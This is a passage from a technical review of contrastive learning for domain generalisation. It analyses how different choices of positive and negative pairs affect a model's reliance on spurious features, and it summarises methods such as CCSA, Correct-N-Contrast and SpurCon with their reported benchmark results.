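Khosla and colleagues first trained the encoder and head with the contrastive loss alone, then discarded the head, froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to $h$. With a 50-layer ResNet, this gave 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.2% for cross-entropy. After fine-tuning on twelve other image collections, the contrastive encoder averaged 84.3% and the cross-entropy encoder 84.7%, so the small advantage did not carry over to new data.

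In domain generalisation, it is more common to train everything at once with a weighted sum, in which $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrastive term:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{con}}.$$

Wei and colleagues start from this objective, though they report that adding a contrastive loss without other changes can lower accuracy. *UNIGEN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sum to classify text as positive or negative, with different kinds of review as the domains. The paper gives the example of the word "long", which is negative when it describes the wait at a restaurant but positive when it describes a laptop's battery life.

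The two losses usually apply to different vectors: the classifier uses $h$ and the contrastive loss uses $z$. The reason is empirical. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) tested a self-supervised version, in which the only positive is another altered copy of the anchor. A linear classifier was over ten percentage points more accurate on $h$ than on $z$. The proposed explanation is that the contrastive loss removes information from $z$. For example, a classifier could tell original images from edge-filtered ones 96.6% of the time using $h$ but only 56.3% using $z$, compared with 50% for guessing.

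Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, offer a theory for linear networks in which training makes each successive layer weight the features more unequally, so the layer before the head is less specialised than the head's output. They argue that the same mechanism makes supervised contrastive learning more robust. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that researchers have since added heads to other kinds of training, including supervised learning, with significant improvements.

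The head can help domain generalisation by protecting information in $h$ that may be useful in an unseen domain. But it can also remove domain information by itself, so the vectors $z$ may look the same in every domain while $h$, the classifier's input, still encodes colour. A plot of $z$ in which the domains are well mixed is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the domain.

### Four kinds of pair

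The supervised contrastive loss uses class labels and ignores domain labels. Sorting its pairs by both class and domain shows how it affects a feature that marks the domain. Suppose the representation in the running example records only colour, so red items lie together and blue items lie together elsewhere. The last column counts the pairs in a batch of 9 red circles, 1 blue circle, 1 red triangle and 9 blue triangles, which has the same proportions as the source data.

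| Pair | Example | Loss is lower if the two are | Does colour alone achieve this? | Pairs in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-domain positive | two red circles | close | yes | 72 |
| Cross-domain positive | red circle, blue circle | close | no | 18 |
| Same-domain negative | red circle, red triangle | far apart | no | 18 |
| Cross-domain negative | red circle, blue triangle | far apart | yes | 82 |

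Only cross-domain positives and same-domain negatives penalise reliance on the domain. Colour alone satisfies every same-domain positive and cross-domain negative, which together make up 154 of the 190 pairs here (81%). The network extracts shape with a 20% error rate, so shape satisfies only 126 of the 190 pairs (66%).

The two useful kinds of pair have different effects. A same-domain negative, such as a red circle and a red triangle, forces the encoder to record something other than colour, such as shape, because both items have the same colour. It does not remove colour, because an encoder that records both features already separates the two items. A cross-domain positive, such as a red circle and a blue circle, pushes the encoder to discard colour, since any difference between red and blue in the representation keeps the circles apart. It does not require the encoder to record shape,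 because an encoder that sends every input to the same point satisfies all the positives.

Jeon, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* that pushing cross-domain negatives away also pushes the domains apart, which works against the cross-domain positives.

### The loss on one batch

A red circle chosen as the anchor from this batch has 9 positives (8 red, 1 blue) and 10 negatives (1 red, 9 blue). Sorting by colour correctly separates 17 of these 19 items into positives and negatives. When the anchor is the lone blue circle, it gets only 1 of 19 right, but there is only one such anchor for every nine red circles.

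To get from counts to losses, consider representations that put each item at one of two points, with ten items at each. Let $\rho$ be the similarity between the points and $q$ the fraction of positive pairs that the representation splits between them. Each anchor then shares its point with nine other items and has ten at the other point, and the average loss works out as

$$L=\ln\!\big(9+10\,e^{-(1-\rho)/\tau}\big)+q\,\frac{1-\rho}{\tau}.$$

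The first term falls as the points move apart, while the second grows because every split positive pair also moves apart. Sorting by colour splits 18 of the 90 positive pairs, which are all the cross-domain ones, so $q=0.20$. Sorting by extracted shape misplaces two circles and two triangles, which splits 32 of the 90, so $q=0.36$. With $\tau=0.1$, the losses are as follows.

| Representation | $q$ | Loss with opposite points | Lowest loss over all spacings |
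|---|---|---|---|
| True shape | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 (opposite, $\rho=-1$) |
| Colour | 0.20 | 6.20 | 2.72 ($\rho=0.85$) |
| Extracted shape | 0.36 | 9.31 | 2.89 ($\rho=0.93$) |

An encoder that maps every input to the same point has a loss of $\ln 19=2.94$. At this temperature, opposite points are therefore a bad choice for any feature that makes mistakes, and both colour and extracted shape have a lower loss when their two points are close together.

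True shape would have by far the lowest loss, but the encoder cannot extract it reliably from these poor images. Of the two features it can extract, colour has the lower loss. This holds at any temperature, because the representation with the smaller $q$ has the lower loss at any given spacing. Cross-entropy was also lower for colour (0.33) than for shape (0.50), so adding the unweighted contrastive loss to it does not reverse the order.

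The gradient shows how the majority keeps the two colours apart. At the best spacing for an encoder that uses only colour, the nine blue triangles push each red-circle anchor away from the blue point with a combined weight of 0.18, while the blue circle pulls it back with a weight of only 0.09. When the blue circle is the anchor, the nine red circles pull it towards the red point with a combined weight of 0.82, and the red triangle pushes it away with a weight of 0.02. The small outward forces on the nine red circles exactly cancel the large inward force on the blue circle. The strong pull on the blue circle shows that it is in the wrong place, but the encoder can move it separately from the blue triangles only by using shape or by memorising that item.

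The preference for colour comes from the unequal class frequencies. If the batch had five items of each combination, sorting by colour would split 50 of the 90 positive pairs, or 56%. Separating the points lowers the loss only when $q$ is below 10/19, or 53%, so it would be better to ignore colour. Extracting shape would still lower the loss to 2.89.

### Class collapse at the minimum

The true-shape row of the table is an instance of a general result. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the loss reaches its minimum exactly when all training examples of a class share a single point (class collapse) and these class points are spread evenly over the sphere. With two classes, the points are opposite each other. With $K$ classes, any two class points have similarity $-1/(K-1)$, which is −1/6 for the seven classes of PACS.

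The proof assumes that the classes are equally common, that the space has enough dimensions to fit the points, and that the encoder can place the training examples anywhere. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) calls such an encoder "infinitely powerful". *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier, 2026) drops the assumption about class sizes and proves that each class still collapses to a single point, at any temperature, and that the arrangement of points is unique up to rotation and reflection. The points are generally not evenly spread when class sizes differ, because the similarity between two classes depends on how many examples each has.

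Real networks come close to this on their training data. Graf and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured a loss of 824.731, and the theoretical minimum was 824.487.

Collapse is attractive because it implies class-conditional invariance, which means that within each class, the representation has the same distribution in every domain. If all source circles lie at one point, red and blue circles have the same representation. *Generalization Beyond Feature Alignment* (Liu, Tian et al., 2022) describes this invariance as the main goal of contrastive learning in domain generalisation. Class-conditional invariance differs from marginal invariance, which means that the representation has the same distribution in every domain when all classes are pooled. In the running example, collapse would put nine in ten red items at the circle point but only one in ten blue items, which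 is correct because the domains contain different proportions of circles.

The theorem covers only training examples, which all come from the source domains, so it does not determine where the encoder will put a green circle. Wei and colleagues make the same point about contrastive learning in general, which clusters the domains it trains on but may put a class's examples from an unseen domain somewhere else. In the running example, the problem extends to new images from the source domains. An encoder can bring the loss down to 2.20 on those poor images only by memorising the ones whose shape is misleading, and that does not help with new images.

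*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) also shows a gap between training and test data in theory. It constructs encoders that minimise the training loss but do not collapse the classes on test data, then proves that the minimiser with the smallest weights does collapse them. In the same analysis, gradient descent learns features of subclasses early and unlearns them later. Red circles are a subclass of circles, so training might remove domain features in the same way. However, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the analysis concerns a different contrastive loss, which is rarely used in practice.

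Cross-entropy has the same kind of minimum. Graf and colleagues proved that it also collapses each class to a point, provided the length of the representation is bounded and the classifier's weights are penalised. The bound matters because it limits the length available for the class scores, so any length used to record the domain reduces them. Without it, an encoder can record the domain in directions the classifier ignores without increasing the loss. Class-conditional invariance on the sources is therefore not unique to contrastive training, and any advantage must come from how training reaches the minimum.

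In Graf and colleagues' experiments, contrastive training produced tighter clusters than cross-entropy and made random labels harder to memorise. As more labels were flipped at random, the number of steps needed to fit the training set grew roughly in proportion to the share flipped under cross-entropy, but faster than that under the contrastive loss. This might help with domain generalisation, because a network can go on using colour if it memorises the images where colour points to the wrong class. However, random labels are not the same as a spurious feature, and the experiments had no separate domains.

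Complete collapse may not even be desirable, because it discards all differences within a class, some of which could be useful on new data. Lee and colleagues study a mixture of the supervised loss and a self-supervised one:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{self}}.$$

The self-supervised part treats other examples of the class as negatives, which spreads them out. With equal class sizes and enough dimensions, every pair of examples in the same class has the same similarity at the optimum, and suitable choices of $\alpha$ and the temperature keep that similarity below 1. Red circles would then be no closer to each other than to blue circles, so a class can in principle keep some variety without splitting into domains.

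### The early pairwise methods

Liu and colleagues name CCSA and MASF as the first contrastive methods in domain generalisation. Both predate the supervised contrastive loss and use older distance-based losses. Motiian, Piccirilli and colleagues (2017) introduced CCSA (classification and contrastive semantic alignment) in *Unified Deep Supervised Domain Adaptation and Generalization*. They designed it for domain adaptation with a handful of labelled target examples, pairing each with source examples. To extend it to domain generalisation, they paired the source domains with one another.

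For two examples at distance $r$ in the representation, the loss is $\tfrac12r^2$ if they have the same class and $\tfrac12\max(0,m-r)^2$ if they have different classes. The margin $m$ is the distance beyond which the loss no longer pushes a different-class pair apart. The method averages the loss separately over same-class and different-class pairs, and adds a weighted classification loss.

CCSA uses only cross-domain pairs. It therefore drops the same-domain positives, which colour satisfies anyway, and every positive it keeps penalises colour. But it also has no same-domain negatives, and colour can satisfy all the negatives it does have. As a result, colour still gives a slightly lower loss than shape in the running example. If the representation records only colour, every pair in the loss has the same distance $r$, and the best choice, $r=m/2$, gives a loss of $0.25m^2$. With extracted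 shape alone, 32% of the positives are split and 32% of the negatives coincide on average, and the lowest loss is about $0.27m^2$.

Motiian and colleagues reported gains on two benchmarks. On handwritten digits rotated by six different angles, CCSA averaged 89.1%, against 87.5% for an earlier autoencoder-based method. On VLCS it beat their own baseline, a network trained without the contrastive loss. That baseline may have been weak. *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features* (Dou, Castro and colleagues, 2019) later reported 72.2% on VLCS for plain training, while the published figures for CCSA average 70.2%.

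Dou and colleagues' method, MASF, draws pairs at random from all the source domains, so it includes all four kinds. Applying the pairwise loss directly to the features reduced accuracy on unseen domains, so they applied it to the output of a small extra network, much like a projection head. They also worried that pulling each class to a single point would be too strict for domains as different as photos and sketches, so in such cases they used a triplet loss, which only requires the anchor to be closer to a positive than to a negative by some margin.

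MASF also makes the pattern of confusions between classes similar across domains. At each training step, it splits the source domains, updates the network on some of them, and then adjusts the original parameters so that the updated network does well on the rest. On PACS, with the older AlexNet architecture, plain training averaged 71.7% accuracy, adding only the triplet loss raised this to 73.2%, and the full method reached 75.2%. With a 50-layer ResNet, plain training already reached 81.1%, and the full method's gain fell from 3.5 points to 1.5.

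## Choosing and weighting pairs by domain

Only cross-domain positives and same-domain negatives discourage reliance on the domain, and they are a minority of the pairs in the running example's batch. Researchers have tried both dropping some of the other pairs and giving these two kinds more weight.

### Dropping negatives from other domains

Jeon and colleagues keep all the positives of the supervised contrastive loss but leave out the cross-domain negatives. With $D(i)$ for the other examples in the batch from the anchor's domain, their loss for anchor $i$ is

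$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in P(i)\cup D(i)}e^{s_{ia}/\tau}}.$$

The only change is to the denominator, which used to include the whole batch. For example, the positives for a photo of a dog are a cartoon dog, a sketched dog and a stylised version of the same photo, which the method creates by altering texture statistics inside the network. The negatives are photos of other classes. A sketched horse is in neither group, so the loss does not push sketches away from photos. The method needs a class label and a domain label for every training example.

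In the running example, removing the cross-domain negatives removes the advantage of colour. Under the full loss, an encoder that recorded only colour had a lower loss than one that sends every input to the same point. Now the single-point encoder has a loss of 2.361, and any gap between red and blue raises it. A gap between the extracted shapes still lowers the loss, but only to 2.356. The loss therefore penalises colour but does little to encourage shape, because each red circle has just one negative left. Class separation then depends mostly on the classification loss, which is still lower for colour than for shape.

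Jeon and colleagues report that the ordinary supervised contrastive loss lowers accuracy in domain generalisation, but their ablation doesn't compare it directly with their own loss. On PACS with an 18-layer ResNet, adding their loss to the rest of the method raised average accuracy from 84.75% to 85.86%, with the largest gain on sketches (79.30% to 81.19%). These gains are relative to using no contrastive loss, so the choice of pairs may account for only part of them.

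*FixCLR* (2025) does nearly the opposite, for data with few class labels. It keeps the negatives from every domain and drops the positives, on the grounds that cross-entropy already pulls each class together to some degree. Whether this discourages reliance on the domain should depend on how common each class is in each domain. In the running example, colour satisfies 82 of the 100 negatives and extracted shape about 68. If circles and triangles were equally common in both domains, colour would satisfy only 50.

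Separating domains may be harmless in some layers of the network. *Domain Decorrelation with Potential Energy Ranking* (Pei, Sun and colleagues, 2022) deliberately separates them in the early layers. A ranking loss there pulls examples of an anchor's own class and domain closest to it, followed by its class in other domains, other classes in its domain, and finally other classes in other domains. In the later layers, a second loss pulls each class together regardless of domain. On PACS, the early ranking raised accuracy from 81.86% to 83.72%, the later clustering alone raised it to 82.60%, and both together raised it to 84.18%. However, the ranking also separates classes, which could explain its gain.

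### Keeping only the informative pairs

A stricter approach is to use nothing but cross-domain positives and same-domain negatives. Guo and Lovell (2023), in *Domain-aware Triplet loss in Domain Generalization*, do this with triplets. For an anchor $a$, they take a positive $p$ of the same class from another domain and a negative $n$ of another class from the same domain. The loss is

$$L=\max\big(0,\;D(a,p)-D(a,n)+m\big),$$

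where $D$ is the distance between representations and $m$ is the margin. If the anchor is a red circle, the positive is a blue circle and the negative is a red triangle. An encoder that records only colour gets both distances wrong, since it puts the red circle far from the blue one and on top of the red triangle. Like Jeon and colleagues' loss, this one needs class and domain labels.

Guo and Lovell's ablation isolates the choice of pairs. On PACS with a 50-layer ResNet, cross-entropy with batch normalisation averaged 84.2%, adding an ordinary triplet loss gave 85.9%, and adding the domain-aware version gave 87.3%. The choice of pairs added 1.4 points, slightly less than the 1.7 points from adding an ordinary triplet loss. It improved results on all four target domains, by 0.7 points (cartoons) to 2.7 points (art).

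This may overstate the benefit a little. Guo and Lovell used a margin of 15, which was about the best value for the domain-aware loss in their plot of accuracy on the target domains. The ordinary triplet loss might do better with another margin. Normalisation mattered more than the choice of pairs. Scaling every representation to length 1 reduced accuracy on PACS to between 83.6% and 85.3%, depending on how they combined it with batch normalisation. On VLCS, training did not converge without that scaling.

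### Inferring groups from a first model's mistakes

Sometimes nobody has recorded the feature that causes the trouble. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, infer it from a plainly trained model. If that model relies on colour, it predicts "circle" for red items and "triangle" for blue ones, so its predictions reveal the colour. The method has two stages:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, with strong weight decay or early stopping so that it cannot memorise the exceptions. Record its prediction for every training example, or cluster its representations and record the cluster.
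2. Train a new network. For each anchor, draw $M$ positives with the same class but a different recorded prediction, and $N$ negatives with a different class but the same recorded prediction.

The contrastive loss for an anchor has the usual softmax form, but only the selected examples enter it:

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_{m'=1}^{M}e^{s_{m'}/\tau}+\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{s_n/\tau}}.$$

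The full objective is $\lambda L_{\text{con}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{class}}$. In the running example, a red circle's positives would be blue circles and its negatives would be red triangles. Guo and Lovell use domain labels to choose these same pairs, whereas training with this objective needs only class labels. However, the researchers tuned the method on a validation set with labels for the spurious feature.

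In 2022, Correct-N-Contrast had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA among the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested without group labels. It reached 88.5% and 88.8%, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for plain training. Group DRO, which uses the true group labels to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst, reached 89.9% and 88.9%. Correct-N-Contrast had lower average accuracy than plain training, with 90.9% compared with 97.3% on Waterbirds and 89.9% compared with 94.9% on CelebA.

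The ablation changes only how the method selects pairs.

| Positives | Negatives | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class | 82.2% | 79.2% |
| Same class, different prediction | Same prediction, any class | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class, same prediction | 88.5% | 88.8% |

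On Waterbirds, choosing pairs by class alone did no better than plain training. Restricting the positives produced most of the improvement on both datasets, and restricting the negatives added 6 to 10 points.

These gains are far larger than the 1.4 points on PACS, but they don't measure generalisation to an unseen domain, because the test images in Waterbirds and CelebA belong to the same groups as the training images, only in different proportions. The size of the gains also depends on the baselines. Puli and colleagues' plainly trained networks did much better than these baselines, and on Waterbirds they beat Puli and colleagues' own run of Correct-N-Contrast. The ablation is better evidence for the choice of pairs than the comparison with plain training is.

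The method has no projection head. Adding one reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.5% to 82.4%, perhaps because the head removed the unwanted feature only from its own output.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to bring the groups together. They define the alignment loss as the average distance between representations of same-class examples from different groups, taking the largest value when a class has more than two groups. They prove that, for each class $y$,

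$$L_{\text{worst}}(y)-L_{\text{avg}}(y)\;\le\;BC_1\,L_{\text{align}}(y)+\max_g C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(|G_y|/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $B$ limits the size of the classifier's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, $|G_y|$ is the number of groups in the class and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The bound is loose when a group is small. With two groups, 100 examples in the smaller one and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone is over half the largest possible loss. The bound also limits only the gap between groups, and an encoder that sends every input to one point has no gap but is useless.

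### Weighting negatives through the temperature

Dropping every cross-domain negative leaves fewer comparisons to learn from. In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026) keep every negative but give more weight to those that seem to come from the anchor's domain. Their method is used in self-supervised pre-training and needs domain labels but no class labels.

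At the start of each epoch, they train a linear domain discriminator on the encoder's current representations. Its output gives $w_{ij}$, the estimated probability that negative $j$ comes from the same domain as anchor $i$. One version of the method takes the anchor's domain from its label, and the other estimates the domains of both examples. Each negative then gets its own temperature,

$$\tau_{ij}=\max\!\Big(\tau_\alpha+\tau_\beta\big(\tfrac{1}{N_D}-w_{ij}\big),\;\tau_{\min}\Big),$$

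where $N_D$ is the number of domains. If the discriminator cannot tell the domains apart, $w_{ij}=1/N_D$ and every temperature equals $\tau_\alpha$, which gives the ordinary loss. The discriminator's own loss does not affect the encoder, so this is not adversarial training.

The temperature has a strong effect because a negative's push is proportional to $e^{s_{ij}/\tau_{ij}}/\tau_{ij}$. Validation selected $\tau_\alpha=0.175$ and $\tau_\beta=1$ for the version that estimates both domains. With two domains, these values give a temperature of 0.125 to a negative with a 55% chance of sharing the anchor's domain, and 0.225 to one with a 45% chance. If both have a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor, the first pushes about eleven times as hard, so the method can come close to dropping the second. For negatives that are very dissimilar to the anchor, a lower temperature reduces the push.

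Lewis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 3s and 5s. The digits were red in one source domain and blue in the other, with random variation in shade. They tuned on purple digits and tested on green ones, so this is a case of diversity shift. After pre-training, they fitted a linear classifier with 1%, 10% or all of the digit labels. The table gives its accuracy on the green digits. The 1% results are averages over five runs.

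| Pre-training | 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 78.4% | 77.4% | 71.6% |
| Same-domain negatives only | 72.8% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| Weighted, anchor's domain known | 80.7% | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| Weighted, both domains estimated | 81.9% | 90.3% | 87.1% |

With only 69 labelled digits (1%), using only same-domain negatives was worse than using all negatives equally, even though it removed the most domain information. A separate classifier could identify the source domain from the resulting representations only 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. With more labels, using only same-domain negatives helped a lot, by 17 points with all labels. Weighting the negatives beat the ordinary loss at every number of labels, but with all labels it had little or no advantage over using only same-domain negatives.

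The method failed when all the digits in a domain had exactly the same colour. The two weighted versions scored 52.4% and 50.3% on green digits, which is close to guessing. A classifier could still identify the source domain at least 99% of the time, so pre-training had not removed colour. The colours in the running example also don't vary within a domain. Randomly altering the colours during ordinary contrastive pre-training gave 97.8% in the main experiment, but this requires knowing in advance that colour is the problem.

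### Weighting positives by patient and spurious cue

Medical images add another difficulty, because two patients differ in many ways besides their diagnosis. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, August 2026) uses patient identity to find more closely matched pairs. One of its tasks is to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on a chest X-ray. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead. Two X-rays of the same patient with the same diagnosis, only one of which shows a tube, make an especially informative positive pair.

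The method splits an anchor's positives into three sets and gives each a weight:

| Set | Patient | Spurious cue | Weight $\alpha_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | same | different | 4 |
| $P_2$ | same | same | 2 |
| $P_3$ | different | either | 1 |

All three sets contain only examples of the anchor's class. The loss for an anchor is

$$L_i=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{s_{ia}/\tau}}.$$

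Dividing by the size of each set stops the many pairs in $P_3$ from outweighing the few in $P_1$. The denominator still includes the whole batch, so all the negatives remain.

An expert labels the spurious cue in ten images for each combination of class and cue. The method then averages the representations of these images for each cue label and gives every other image the label of the nearer average. It trains only a small network on top of fixed representations from BiomedCLIP, a foundation model pretrained on biomedical images and text, or from the general model CLIP for natural images. A logistic regression then classifies the network's output.

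Because the encoder is fixed, a simple baseline is to fit the logistic regression directly to the original representations, giving more weight to rare combinations of class and cue. This is close to careful last-layer fitting, which evaluations of contrastive methods often omit as a comparison.

| Worst-group accuracy | Logistic regression | With group weights | SpurCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.1% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
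| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 35.6% | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| ISIC 2020 (skin lesions) | 0.0% | 58.6% | 65.0% |

Group weights alone account for most of the improvement. SpurCon adds 7.7 points on Waterbirds, 6.4 on skin lesions and 2.0 on chest X-rays. The skin lesion figure is the least certain because the test set has only 27 malignant lesions pictured with a ruler, which is the spurious cue in that dataset. If those are the worst group, a gain of 6.4 points means fewer than two more images classified correctly.

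Nadir and colleagues tested the weights on synthetic images of shapes with one or two holes, where the background is the spurious cue and colour corresponds to the patient. Training with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.2%. Equal weights for the three sets gave 60.3%, a higher weight for $P_1$ alone gave 78.5%, and a descending order of weights gave 80.7%. The difference between the last two is within the variation between runs, so the benefit came mainly from the higher weight for $P_1$. It is odd that equal weights did not help, because dividing by set size already gives $P_1$ a third of the total weight whenever all three sets are present.

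### When a batch has few cross-domain positives

Most of these losses depend on pairs that may be rare. In the running example, blue circles make up 5% of the source data, so a random batch of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none ($0.95^{20}$), which leaves any red circles without a cross-domain positive. Having many classes causes the same problem, even if they are equally common. Jeon and colleagues used batches of 42 images from each of three source domains. With OfficeHome's 65 classes, such a batch would contain no image of an anchor's class from the other two domains about 27% of the time. Jeon and colleagues' stylised copies help because they give every anchor at least one positive in another style, though an artificial one.

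Another solution is to build the batch around the pairs. Zhang and colleagues select positives for each anchor from the whole training set. Nadir and colleagues offer two samplers, one that groups images of the same patient and one that balances the combinations of class and cue. They used the balancing sampler for both medical datasets, so some batches may have had few pairs in $P_1$. Drawing the same few examples repeatedly also makes them easier for the network to memorise.

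Cao and colleagues instead compare averages. For each class in each domain, they compute the mean prediction $\mu$, then apply a supervised contrastive loss to these means:

$$L_{\text{const}}=-\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\ln\frac{e^{s(\mu_i,\mu_p)}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{s(\mu_i,\mu_a)}}.$$

The running example has four means. The mean for blue circles counts as much as the mean for red circles, although it is computed from a ninth as many items. Every positive pair combines items from different domains, so separating red from blue always raises this loss. The method requires both class and domain labels.

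Cao and colleagues add a second contrastive loss in which negatives provide the main signal. With $s$ for the similarity between two predictions, it is

$$L_i=-\ln\left\{\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\frac{\sum_{n\in N(i)}(1-s_{in})}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}(1-s_{ia})}\right\}.$$

Each negative pushes the anchor away harder when the negatives as a group are close to it, as they often are when the anchor belongs to a rare class. The researchers argue that this keeps common classes from crowding out rare ones. In the running example, though, the loss still favours colour, as cross-entropy does, because the two losses differ only by a constant for colour alone and for extracted shape alone. Any pressure against colour has to come from the means.

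These methods don't work for a class that occurs in only one domain, because it has no cross-domain positives to sample or average. FOND, a method by Kaai and colleagues, weights pairs to account for such classes.

### When the labels are missing or wrong

Domain labels often need no extra annotation, since a hospital knows which images are its own, but they may not identify the harmful feature. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour does not mark the domain. Two images with the same label from different domains share a colour 74% of the time, and two images with different labels from the same domain differ in colour 75% of the time on average. The digit follows the same pattern in only 62.5% of pairs of either kind, so choosing pairs by domain would still favour colour.

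Correct-N-Contrast could detect the colour there, because a plainly trained model relies on it. It has the opposite weakness on data like PACS, where the estimated correlation shift is zero. If the first model classifies nearly all the source images correctly, few pairs of images share a class but differ in their predictions, so the method has few positives to train on.

Wrong labels do the most damage when informative examples are rare. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of training images have the usual colour for their class. They replaced a share of the true colour labels at random.

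| Share of labels replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 80.6% | 76.5% | 61.3% | 53.2% |

Replacing 1% of the labels makes falsely marked exceptions outnumber the real ones, which are only 0.5% of the images. Even so, the method lost just four points at that level. It also declined less than Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong and fell from 78.4% to 43.6% over the same range.

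SpurCon is fairly robust to an expert's mistakes because it averages over several marked images. On skin lesions, 10% wrong expert labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 64.0%, and 20% lowered it to 58.9%. Errors in the labels that the method assigns to the remaining images lowered accuracy more. With 20% of those labels wrong, it was 54.7%, below the 58.6% of the weighted logistic regression. Without patient information, the method can still split the positives by spurious cue alone.

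### When the weights are too high

In two studies, accuracy fell only slightly when the contrastive loss was weighted above its best value. With Correct-N-Contrast on the same version of Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.4% at $\lambda=0.2$ to 77.4% at 0.8, then fell to 75.8% at 0.9. Pei and colleagues' accuracy on PACS peaked at 84.20% with a weight of 0.2 and was still 83.60% at 0.9, compared with 81.86% without their loss. Weights are not comparable between methods because each loss has its own scale; Jeon and colleagues, for example, used weights of 12 and 6.

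Weights on particular positives can also be very large. Nadir and colleagues tried weights from 4 to 100,000 for $P_1$. On the skin lesion validation data, worst-group accuracy was 67.5% with a weight of 4 and 67.7% with 50,000. Such a small difference is plausible because the negatives stay in the denominator whatever the weight, so the classes cannot simply merge. The weight would also matter less if few batches contained $P_1$ pairs.

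Removing the negatives altogether hurts accuracy more clearly. Zhang and colleagues replaced their contrastive loss with the alignment loss, which only pulls same-class examples together. On Waterbirds, the groups moved much closer together and worst-group accuracy was about the same (88.9% against 88.5%), but average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.3%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.8% to 85.9% and average accuracy from 89.9% to 82.3%.

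Other settings can help some target domains and harm others. As Guo and Lovell raised the triplet margin on PACS, accuracy improved on cartoons and sketches but declined on art and photos. They suggest that art and photos resemble the images used for pretraining, so the network loses useful information when the loss breaks up the domain clusters. Accuracy was most sensitive to the temperature. In Lewis and colleagues' experiments with 1% of the labels, a base temperature of 1.0 reduced accuracy on green digits to about 50% for both weighted versions, whatever the value of $\tau_\beta$.

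## Classes that appear in only one domain

Some classes occur in only one source domain. *Addressing Data Scarcity in Domain Generalization for Computer Vision Applications* (Kaai, 2024) gives the example of factory inspection, where a defect may occur in only one type of product. Kaai and colleagues call such classes domain-linked, and use the term domain-shared for classes that occur in several source domains. The classifier has to recognise both kinds in the target domain.

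The difficulty appears if we add squares to the running example and assume that every shape is now easy to read. The red domain contains equal numbers of circles, triangles and squares, and the blue domain contains equal numbers of circles and triangles. Since the source domains contain no blue squares, the training loss does not depend on what the network would do with one.

When the anchor is a square, the same-domain negatives (red circles and red triangles) still train the encoder to represent shape. But squares have no cross-domain positives, so no pair trains the encoder to discard their colour. It can encode squares by their red colour as well as their four corners, and so place a green square somewhere else. Class-conditional invariance doesn't rule this out, because squares have only one source distribution and there is no second one to match it to.

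*On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (Yang, Wang and Katabi, 2022) reports accuracy on combinations of domain and class that had no training examples, although each domain supplied examples of other classes. On TerraIncognita, plain training scored 14.4% on these combinations, against 85.6% on combinations with more than 100 training examples. The figures were 32.9% and 84.6% on VLCS, and 63.3% and 87.8% on OfficeHome. Some of the gap may be due to harder classes. But this test is easier than the domain-linked case, because a class missing from one domain could still occur in several others.

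Sivaprasad et al. (2022), in *Class-Wise Domain Generalization*, held out a different domain for each class. Accuracy was lower than in the usual test, even though the training data covered every domain. A method's performance in one test was also a poor predictor of its performance in the other.

### Why hiding the domain can erase the class

A common way to remove domain information is adversarial training, in which the encoder is trained to make a domain discriminator fail. If this succeeds completely, the result is marginal invariance. But when squares appear only in the red domain, their shape identifies the domain, and Kaai and colleagues warn that the training then pushes the encoder to remove shape as well as colour.

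In the example, a third of the red items are squares and none of the blue ones are. Under marginal invariance, the classifier's predictions have the same distribution in both domains, so it must label the same share $q$ of items as squares in each. It therefore gets at least $\tfrac13-q$ of the red items wrong and at least $q$ of the blue ones. Averaged over two equal domains, the error is at least one in six. The classifier could miss every square, label a third of the blue items as squares, or do some of each.

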